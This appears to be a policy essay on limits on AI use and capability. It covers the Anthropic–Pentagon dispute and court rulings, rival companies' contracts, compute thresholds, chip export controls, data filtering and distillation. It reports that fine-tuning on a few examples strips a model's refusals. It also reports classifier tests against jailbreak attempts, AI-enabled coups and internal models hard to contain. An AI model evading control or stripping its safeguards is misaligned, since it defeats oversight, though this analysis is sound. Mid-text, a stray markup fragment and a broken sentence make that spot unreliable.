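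The risk that a future government will misuse a capability is not enough by itself to justify a ban. A dictator could also misuse an army, a court system or a land register, and nobody proposes abolishing those. A leader willing to break rules on use could also repeal a ban and buy the forbidden tool, so a capability restriction mainly delays misuse. The length of the delay depends on what the new leader would have to rebuild. Installing interception equipment across a national phone network would take years, and records of where people went last year can't be recreated if nobody kept them. Facial recognition software is much easier to get. In New Orleans, police began receiving alerts from a private camera network. The argument from a change of government is therefore stronger for stored data and built-in infrastructure than for products a government can buy at short notice.

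The risk also adds up over time. If, for illustration, a capability has a 2% chance each year of falling into the hands of a thief or a leader who ignores the rules, the chance is about 10% over five years and about 45% over 30. Surveillance systems do last that long. SHAMROCK ran for 30 years, and phone companies have been subject to CALEA for 32. A lawmaker who trusts the current officials has considered only a small part of the period in which the system could do harm.

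A new leader who inherits an AI system may also need fewer people's help to misuse it. To turn a wiretap system on political opponents, a president needs analysts to listen and technicians to keep it running, and any of them might refuse or tell a reporter. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI could do much of the work that has always required other people's cooperation. They are mainly concerned with illegal seizures of power, but it is reasonable to infer that the argument also applies to an elected successor who inherits a surveillance system, since changing a program's instructions is easier than persuading a roomful of analysts. Developers can train a model to refuse some orders, but a government that holds the weights can retrain it. If the government rents the model from a company, the company may still be able to refuse.

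## How are limits on the use of AI enforced, and did they hold against the Pentagon?

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a person deciding. The Pentagon declared the company a risk to national security and got models from its competitors instead.

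### What can hold a limit in place?

A limit on the use of a model can be enforced through the model's training, programs that monitor requests, the customer's contract or the law.

Developers train models to refuse some requests. According to the federal appeals court ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Cir. 2026), Anthropic has blocked Claude from making biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. It also trains Claude to follow a "constitution" of broader principles, such as respect for privacy and political freedom. These refusals are part of the model's weights, so they work even where the company can't see what a customer is doing. But anyone who can retrain the model may be able to remove them. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues stripped most of the refusals from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents.

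Classifiers are separate programs that read the requests and answers on a company's service and can block them or alert staff. In early 2025 Anthropic tested classifiers, aimed mainly at chemical weapons, on 10,000 artificial attempts to trick Claude. The classifiers cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%, and increased refusals of ordinary requests by only 0.38 percentage points.

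Trained refusals and classifiers are better at blocking requests for dangerous knowledge than at preventing surveillance. A request for a nerve agent recipe is easy to recognise, but a request to match a list of phones with a list of addresses looks the same whether it comes from a furniture shop or from an agency compiling a watch list. An agency can also split a large project into many such steps. A contract can forbid surveillance, but the supplier then has to find out what the requests were for. A statute, unlike a contract with one supplier, binds the agency whichever company's model it uses.

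National security agencies began using Claude Gov, a set of models for government, in March 2025. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes what protected the models.

| Layer | Who can remove it | On Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Anyone who can retrain the model | Some remained |
| Classifiers | Whoever runs the service | Scored prompts for risk but could not block them |
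| Usage policy or contract | Both parties by agreement, or the customer by ignoring it | Banned the two disputed uses |
| Statute | Congress | Applied as it would to any tool |

Anthropic could not see the risk scores or the Pentagon's prompts. The usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than the commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. Lin found that the policy was "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. If an analyst had used Claude Gov to track a million Americans, the model might have refused some requests, but Anthropic would probably never have known. There is no evidence that anyone did this.

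The technical layers also interfered with some government work. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic and its partners changed the arrangement so that the agency could do its work. Lin found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the outcome, but the government later cited the episode as a reason to distrust Anthropic.

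### From a contract to a blacklist

The contractual limits caused no recorded trouble for about two years. Defence and intelligence agencies started using Claude in 2024, and a Pentagon security agency cleared Anthropic for top secret work after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Google, OpenAI and xAI received agreements with the same maximum value that summer.

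In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the platform that gives Pentagon staff access to commercial AI. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept an "any lawful use" clause, which would let the Pentagon and its contractors use Claude for anything the law allowed. Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, later testified that Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it needed an exception.

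text's absence of one, so none needs fixing.
</guideline_check>

<rewritten>
On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put the clause into every contract for AI services. Another dispute concerned the 3 January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in the operation, which made him doubt that the software would keep working. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding. Lin noted that, before the department took any action, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told it that the company did not object to that use.

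Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the department had other suppliers, who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude, or he would declare the company a supply-chain risk or possibly invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what is needed for national defence. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both dangerous to the military and indispensable to it.

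Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, just over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* that it supported every lawful national security use apart from its two exceptions.

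On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws: section 3252 of the military code, and section 4713, which is part of a 2018 law on federal purchasing. His department told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the notice, Michael e-mailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

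The formal designations were narrower than Hegseth's announcement. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that government lawyers conceded in court that, under section 3252, defence contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, and could even use it under a general licence to write software for a national security system. But customers had already reacted to the broader announcement, and more than 100 businesses contacted Anthropic with worries about dealing with it. The company estimated that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A supplier in this position could therefore lose far more than the disputed contract, which in Anthropic's case was worth at most $200 million.

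### Why did two courts disagree?

Anthropic had to sue in two places because the 2018 law sends all challenges under it to the D.C. Circuit. On 27 August, Lin set aside the section 3252 designation, the president's order and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation by two votes to one.

| | Judge Lin, California | D.C. Circuit majority |
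|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| Who poses the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Free speech | The government punished criticism | The government acted on a refused contract term |
| Notice to the company | Had to come first | Could come afterwards |

The wording of the statutes explains much of the difference. An American company that openly states its terms is hard to describe as an adversary subverting a system. Bot Mutiny reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the D.C. Circuit majority, had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. But he read section 4713 as requiring no bad motive. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, says the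 majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. Anthropic controls what Claude does and declines to allow some uses, so it met the definition whatever its intentions.

The judges also emphasised different facts about the technology. Michael had warned in his memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Lin found that it could not, because a deployed model does not change, Anthropic cannot access it, and the Pentagon tests each new version before approving it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose inner workings are hard to inspect. Katsas focused instead on future versions, which the department would need and Anthropic would shape through training. The D.C. Circuit also cited occasions when Claude's restrictions had stopped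 it from doing what government users asked.

Those refusals came from a different kind of restriction than the limits in dispute. The case in Lin's record involved a health agency using the commercial model, whereas the two remaining bans on Claude Gov were promises in a contract. The majority's concern about future versions is still reasonable, because tests cannot cover every situation and training might make a model refuse something the Pentagon needs. But the same risk applies to every supplier, including those that accepted the clause.

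The courts disagreed about free speech on largely the same facts, and the difference between the statutes cannot explain why. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the majority's argument from timing. Although Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, the Pentagon gave it work until it refused the contract term. Lin drew the opposite conclusion because the limits had been in the contract for two years without any penalty, and the punishment came the day after Amodei publicly criticised the government's demand.

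The timing doesn't show whether the government acted because of Anthropic's refusal or its criticism, because Amodei's statement of 26 February contained both. Some other evidence supports Lin's view. Michael's memorandum listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk had grown, and government lawyers suggested that the risk would have remained even if Anthropic had signed. But Hegseth's ultimatum was about the contract term, and he kept negotiating after Amodei published an essay in January calling for limits on AI weapons. The government probably had both motives. Lin was also reviewing harsher measures, including the ban on private dealings, which are harder to explain as ordinary purchasing decisions.

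The courts also considered deference to the military. In April the D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges weighing financial harm to one company against judicial management of military AI "during an active military conflict". Lin accepted that courts owe the government deference on national security, but found that the government's own conduct contradicted the risk it claimed. For example, after the designation, officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model, and news reports indicated that the NSA had begun using it.

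### What happens to the next supplier?

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented from the D.C. Circuit's ruling. She interpreted "manipulate" by the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that the law covers deliberate subversion by deception. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly, so she thought the law did not apply. The Clearinghouse's summary states the opposite of her conclusion, apparently because it omits a "not".

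According to Bot Mutiny's account of Henderson's opinion, the company that replaced Anthropic would also have to agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". She argued that, under the majority's reading, a contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions the department finds unreasonable is certain to "manipulate" its product.

She has the better argument about the law's reach. Almost every software company controls how its product works and prohibits some uses, so the majority's definition covers nearly all of them. The remaining checks are two findings the secretary must make in writing: that an exclusion is necessary for national security, and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The majority accepted a "clean break" with Anthropic because examining every contractor's use of Claude would have been slow and uncertain, so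 the second requirement did little to restrain Hegseth.

The ruling also affects every way a supplier can limit use. A company that limits use only by contract may be unable to detect a breach. If it trains the model to refuse requests, or runs classifiers that block them, it gains real control over the product. Under the majority's definition, that control is evidence of risk, so the secretary can more easily describe a safeguard as a threat when it is more effective.

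On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The petition was apparently still undecided on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the full court would probably grant it, because it had reversed rulings for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The section 4713 designation stays in force until a court decides otherwise.

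### What did the other companies sign?

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon on the evening of 27 February, hours after the break with Anthropic. It covers classified work and allows use for all lawful purposes. The first version OpenAI published required the handling of private information for intelligence to comply with the Fourth Amendment, FISA, the National Security Act of 1947, Executive Order 12333 on intelligence, and Pentagon directives. It also ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, as consistent with those authorities. Critics pointed out that this added little to what the law already required.

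On 2 March OpenAI announced stronger wording for its Pentagon contract, stating that, consistent with applicable laws, the department may not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The wording also states that the department understands this to prohibit deliberate tracking or monitoring, including with personal data bought from commercial sellers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, added that the NSA and the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies could not use the service without a new modification to the contract.

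The agreement also relies on where the model runs. OpenAI keeps it in the cloud, operates its own safety systems and assigns security-cleared employees to the work. A drone that has lost its connection cannot use a cloud model, which gives some protection against autonomous weapons. Keeping the model in the cloud protects much less against surveillance, because an agency can analyse a database of Americans' movements there. The arrangement does give OpenAI a chance to notice misuse, which Anthropic lacked with Claude Gov, but its classifiers would have to recognise surveillance that may look like ordinary data processing. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". He was a competitor who had just lost the Pentagon's business, and he gave no evidence that the safeguards had failed.

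The Intercept reported in September 2026 that the Pentagon had asked for "minimal refusal rates". There is a legitimate reason to want them, since a model that refuses to discuss explosives is of little use to a bomb-disposal team. But a refusal rate includes both correct and mistaken refusals. Suppose that out of 10,000 requests, a model refuses 290 by mistake and ten correctly. A supplier told to keep refusals below 1% could fix more than 200 of the mistakes, or it could remove all the refusals, including the ten correct ones. A contract that measured mistaken refusals would serve the bomb-disposal team just as well and give the supplier less reason to remove correct ones.

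Elon Musk's xAI accepted the "all lawful uses" standard for classified systems in February, Axios reported. Google followed in April. According to The Information, Google's agreement allows "any lawful government purpose" and states that the system should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it gives Google no right to veto lawful operations, and requires the company to help adjust the system's safety settings and filters when the government asks. Google's staff could therefore have to loosen safeguards meant to limit the government's use of the system.

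### Would existing law stop the analysis of bought data?

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. An "any lawful use" clause would exclude such surveillance if it were always illegal, but agencies can legally buy records they would need a court order to demand, and no statute defines mass surveillance.

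Suppose a military intelligence office buys a location file covering every phone in Chicago. An analyst asks a model to find the phones that were at an anti-war march, identify their owners and list the owners' contacts. The office says it is looking for foreign funding of the protests. The agencies gave the same kind of reason for putting opponents of the Vietnam War on the NSA's MINARET list. The table applies the authorities in OpenAI's first version to this request.

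| Authority | Effect on the analysis | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth Amendment | Unsettled, because the Supreme Court has not ruled on purchases | The Supreme Court, or a constitutional amendment |
| FISA | Mainly regulates interception and compelled access, not purchases | Congress |
| National Security Act | Mostly organises the agencies | Congress |
| Executive Order 12333 | Allows collection of publicly available information for authorised purposes | The president |
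| Pentagon intelligence rules | Count data that the public can buy as publicly available | The defence secretary, with the attorney general |

None of these clearly prohibits the analysis. The Pentagon's rules bar its intelligence staff from collecting information on Americans solely to monitor protests or other protected speech, but a stated foreign-intelligence purpose may be enough to satisfy the rules. A limit defined by existing law would therefore probably not prevent the analysis, unless a court extended *Carpenter* to purchases of data.

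OpenAI's amended wording is considerably better because it mentions commercially acquired data. Read naturally, it would prohibit the Chicago request, which deliberately tracks Americans. But an agency could argue that it is looking for foreigners and that the Americans in the file are incidental, as they are in Section 702 collection. It could also argue that "consistent with applicable laws" means the clause bans only what the law already bans. OpenAI could dispute both readings if it knew about the search and was willing to confront a customer that had just blacklisted its competitor.

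Anthropic's ban on surveillance applied whether or not the surveillance was legal. The company told the Pentagon that AI had changed what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". In the leaked memorandum, Amodei wrote that near the end of the talks the department offered to accept the company's terms if Anthropic deleted a phrase about analysing data acquired in bulk. This is one side's account, but it suggests that the disagreement was partly about purchased data, not only about who writes the rules. To enforce a limit like this, a supplier needs both Anthropic's stronger wording and OpenAI's better view of what its customer does.

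### The government's case

Hegseth's central argument was that decisions about how the country fights belong to the president and Congress, who answer to voters, and not to Anthropic's unelected executives. He accused the executives of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Only a few companies can build the most capable models, so if they all insisted on the same limit, they would in effect be setting military policy.

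The second argument is about reliability. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier of critical technology creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses. An officer planning a raid must know that the software will work, and cannot stop to ask the supplier what "mass surveillance" means. Michael's account of the proposed phone calls for exceptions, and the questions after the Maduro operation, made this worry more concrete. At the hearing in May, two of the judges added that nobody can fully predict what such a model will do. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao calling it "a fundamental black box".

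Contractors also build Claude into their own products, so Anthropic's terms can affect systems the Pentagon bought from other companies. By removing Claude from all these systems at once, the Pentagon avoids a separate dispute over each one.

These are good reasons for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, and Anthropic never contested its freedom to do so. Amodei repeatedly offered to help move the work elsewhere, and Lin wrote that the department was free to pick its vendors. Just Security likewise argues that the choice of tools inside military systems deserves deference, but that pressing other companies not to deal with Anthropic is a legal sanction and needs a justification that fits it. Anthropic did not hold a veto, because it could be replaced. Hegseth himself said he had many other suppliers to choose from, and OpenAI signed within hours.

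The argument from democracy is also weaker than it seems. Elected officials can set military policy by passing laws, but an appointed secretary imposed the "any lawful use" clause by memorandum, and the clause treats Congress's silence on AI surveillance as permission. The government can fairly answer that this silence leaves the choice to the executive branch, not a company. Still, declining to sell a service is different from overruling an officer who is using it, and the military can plan around limits that a contract sets beforehand. The proposal for phone calls was the weakest part of Anthropic's position because it could have involved the company in decisions during an operation.

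### Limits set by contract and limits set by law

Anthropic kept its two limits, and no evidence has emerged that anyone used Claude to break them. But its contract covered only its own product, and the Pentagon got comparable models from companies with weaker terms, much as police in San Francisco got facial recognition results from neighbouring forces. Anthropic's only real way to enforce the limits was to withdraw, which a customer with several suppliers can tolerate. The limits might have worked better if the largest developers had all insisted on them, although that would have strengthened the government's complaint that unelected executives were making policy.

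The dispute is less informative about limits set by law, because the Pentagon never claimed a right to break the law. An agency that accepts an "any lawful use" clause is still bound by FISA, whichever model it runs, and the FBI's search record is better evidence of how well such statutes restrain agencies in practice. The courts gave mixed rulings on the laws that protect suppliers. Lin's judgment lifted the government-wide ban and allowed other companies to do business with Anthropic, but the D.C. Circuit left Anthropic excluded from the Pentagon's systems.

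When a contract's limits depend on law or government policy, they can loosen without the supplier's agreement. OpenAI's weapons clause bars its system from directing weapons independently where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, and the defence secretary can rewrite Pentagon policy. OpenAI says its agreement fixes the rules as they stood when it signed, and the weapons clause does cite one directive dated January 2023. The surveillance wording OpenAI published includes no such date. If the Pentagon relaxed its intelligence rules and the two sides disagreed about which version applied, OpenAI would have to take the Pentagon to court.

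## Do limits on AI capability last any longer?

Anthropic could limit only its own model, so the Pentagon turned to other suppliers. A capability restriction has the same problem if people can get the capability from a source it doesn't cover. Cutting off other sources is easier for chips than for a model's weights, because people can copy weights.

### Compute thresholds

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks it finds, secure the weights and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10^26. In all three laws, the threshold only determines which developers have extra duties, so it becomes outdated when it no longer covers the models its drafters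 worried about.

Legislators use computation because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model. Even *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, which recommends using technical triggers sparingly, accepts that they are easy to define and measure. But the same amount of computation produces a better model every year. In a January 2025 essay, Anthropic's Dario Amodei guessed that better methods were making training about four times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that took 10^25 operations to train in December 2023, when EU negotiators agreed on their threshold, would take 10^25 ÷ 4^3, or about 1.6 × 10^23, three years later.

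| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed in December 2026 to match a 10^25 model from December 2023 | Time for the requirement to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10^23 | 25 months |
| 4 times | 1.6 × 10^23 | 20 months |
| 10 times | 1.0 × 10^22 | 12 months |

If an Nvidia H100 chip performs 1.44 × 10^18 useful operations an hour and rents for $2 an hour, the original training run would cost about $14 million. At the fourfold rate, training an equally capable model would now cost about $217,000 and use far less computation than the EU's threshold. The saving is probably smaller for developers with little money. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that most of the measured gains depend on the scale of training, so small models have improved more slowly.

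Developers have also been using more compute to train models. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was probably the first model trained with more than 10^25 operations, and the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 such models by mid-2025. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models that are weak by current standards, while missing new models that needed less compute but are as capable as those its drafters had in mind.

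Further training after a model's first, broad stage can also change it a great deal. Under European Commission guidance from July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on the developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. A company could use much less and still make a model considerably better at something dangerous.

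Frazier and Reddie warn that thresholds may lead developers to move abroad or to use efficient methods that are harder to inspect. They don't give an example of a developer doing either, and complying with the duties costs little compared with a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Officials can update these thresholds more easily than Congress could update FISA. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold, or apply the rules to a model below it, without new legislation, and California has to review its definition every year. Maintaining political support for the thresholds may be harder. A US executive order from October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it less than 15 months later.

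### Chips and rented computing power

Since October 2022, companies have needed an American licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. The original rule covered only chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed at which they exchange data. Nvidia responded with the H800, which exchanges data more slowly, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. The Commerce Department changed the rule in October 2023 to cover chips like the H800.

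Smuggling continued. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the White House accused the Chinese developer Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips.

The US government has also loosened the controls. In December 2025, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200, a chip the controls had blocked, to approved Chinese customers if the government got 25% of the revenue.

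Chinese developers could also use advanced chips without importing them. A company in Beijing could rent chips in a Malaysian data centre and train its models on them over the internet. In November 2026, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau announced a rule against such arrangements (BIS, 2026). It took effect on 19 November, about four years after the original controls.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if the seller knows they will go into a data centre that gives Chinese companies more than a certain amount of computing power. The rule counts data centres together if they work as one system over a network. It also applies if the owner of the chips later starts serving Chinese customers above the limit. Data centres already doing so have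 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so a Chinese company could still rent about 760 of them in one place without triggering the rule. At the speed assumed earlier, those chips would take just over a year to perform 10^25 operations and more than ten years to perform 10^26. This allowance is small for frontier training today. But if training becomes four times as efficient each year, by late 2028 the same chips will be able to do as much training as 12,000 H100s can now.

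Morrison Foerster calls the rule an "end-use control", but it is closer to an access restriction because it depends on who gets the computing power, not on what they compute. Its weak point is that sellers have to know who the final customer is. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) mentions a *New York Times* report that the company Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre for Alibaba. To deal with diversion, the rule also requires licences for chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exclusion for qualifying American companies.

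The new rule drops another capability restriction. In January 2025, the Biden administration introduced export controls on some model weights as part of a wider plan for licensing AI chips. In May, the Trump administration announced it wouldn't enforce the plan, and the November rule formally repealed most of it, including the controls on weights.

Chinese developers expect the chip controls to slow them down. According to The Business Times, people familiar with Moonshot's plans said that the usual six months between its major releases could become 12 months or more if it lost all access to overseas computing. Z.AI, another Chinese developer, had hoped to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, by the end of 2026. One source said the new rule could delay it until at least the first quarter of 2027.

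These are predictions from anonymous sources about a rule that was a week old, and a developer that is behind schedule may want to blame the US government. Even if Moonshot's prediction is right, the delay is modest. When a company releases models at regular intervals, its newest model is on average half an interval old, so going from six months between releases to twelve would raise that average age from three months to six.

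Developers also adapt. On 23 November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, and said a new design let it match models about three or four times its size. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* is more pessimistic about Chinese developers' prospects, because American AI companies are restricting access to their models while the US government restricts chips.

### Removing a skill during training

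Moonshot AI tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro less dangerous before publishing it. It announced the model in October 2026, and the *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as the earlier K3 model with much more training. Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data and practice exercises but kept general programming material.

Constantin gives the results of Moonshot's test, which asks models to exploit real software flaws:

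| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, with the material removed | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But it cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement since K3, and anyone who wants a model that is better at hacking can download DeepSeek's. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid publishing weights that would advance the state of the art in AI hacking.

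Filtering probably had a limited effect because hacking overlaps so much with ordinary programming. A model that can find and fix a fault in a program has most of what it needs to exploit one. Moonshot also started from K3's weights, which already contained whatever K3 had learned. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) concludes that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a model has it.

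Filtering may work better against skills that depend on specialised facts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For some, they removed documents containing at least two terms from a list associated with dangerous biology, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the subject, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

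O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of biological text. Earlier safeguards, which developers added after training, had usually failed within a few hundred steps. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone included it in a request or let them search for it. None of the defences tested in the study withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents.

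Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, found that models could recover much faster by another measure. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to about 1 billion parameters, after filtering out the fifth of the training text that was most medical. They then fine-tuned the filtered models on medical papers until the models could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. The largest filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens of these papers, roughly the length of a novel.

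Glarou and Jaggi also tried showing the model some of the removed documents at regular intervals during training and adjusting its weights to make it worse at predicting them. The largest model treated this way needed 2.09 million tokens to recover, about 20 times as many as without this step, but still only about 0.01% of the roughly 20 billion tokens used to train it. The extra resistance grew with model size, which is encouraging, although even their largest model was tiny compared with K3.1 Pro.

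The two results don't directly contradict each other. O'Brien and colleagues measured answers to specialised questions, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical prose, an ability that may recover before detailed knowledge does. Both results suggest that removal makes a capability harder to regain, but not impossible.

Filtering also does little to protect against surveillance, because a developer can't remove the ability to read messages and match records without ruining the model for ordinary office work.

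### Keeping a model from the public

A developer that keeps a model's weights private can restrict access by choosing who uses it. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding software flaws, only to selected companies and maintainers of important software. OpenAI gives security professionals fuller access to its models' cyber abilities once they verify who they are.

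*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes policies that strengthen defenders from those that weaken attackers. Releasing a model to software maintainers first can do both, because it gives them time to fix flaws before criminals get a similar tool. The benefit depends on how quickly maintainers issue fixes and customers install them.

This kind of restriction can fail through a leak or because someone else builds an equivalent. Bloomberg reported in April that a small group of unauthorised users had reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's systems. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, fearing that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. By August two researchers from Brown University had built their own version with about $50,000 of cloud computing, and OpenAI published the original in November.

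Employees at some AI developers want to keep their company's most powerful models in-house. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that internal tests had shown some were hard to contain or control (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Many employees no longer believed that the companies could release their strongest models safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

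Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and there are good reasons to agree. Thieves can steal the weights of an unreleased model. Employees can misuse it, and a model that is hard to control can damage the company's own network. If the company uses it for research, it may help build a more powerful successor while the public knows little about either. Withholding a model protects people from misuse by customers, which is a large part of the risk, but it does much less to prevent harm that begins inside the developer, the danger that Ball and Ramakrishnan emphasised.

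### Copies and imitations

How long one company's restraint matters depends on how soon another publishes a comparable model. O'Brien and colleagues cited estimates that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by six to twelve months. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index on 3 December. The best open-weight models are still some months behind the strongest public models.

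The gap varies by task. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, compared with 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The gap with the companies' unreleased models is presumably larger. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that Chinese models could lag by up to nine months as American restrictions tighten.

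One way to catch up is distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The developer doesn't need the stronger model's weights and can avoid much of the expensive work of discovering what good answers look like. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated distillation methods. Distillation could undercut the chip controls, because computing power that Americans paid for helps to train the Chinese model.

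In September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique, and it is common among developers everywhere. It isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit customers from using their models' answers to build competing models. An American official told Reuters that the US government saw distillation as the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, and Z.AI's design changes give that view some support.

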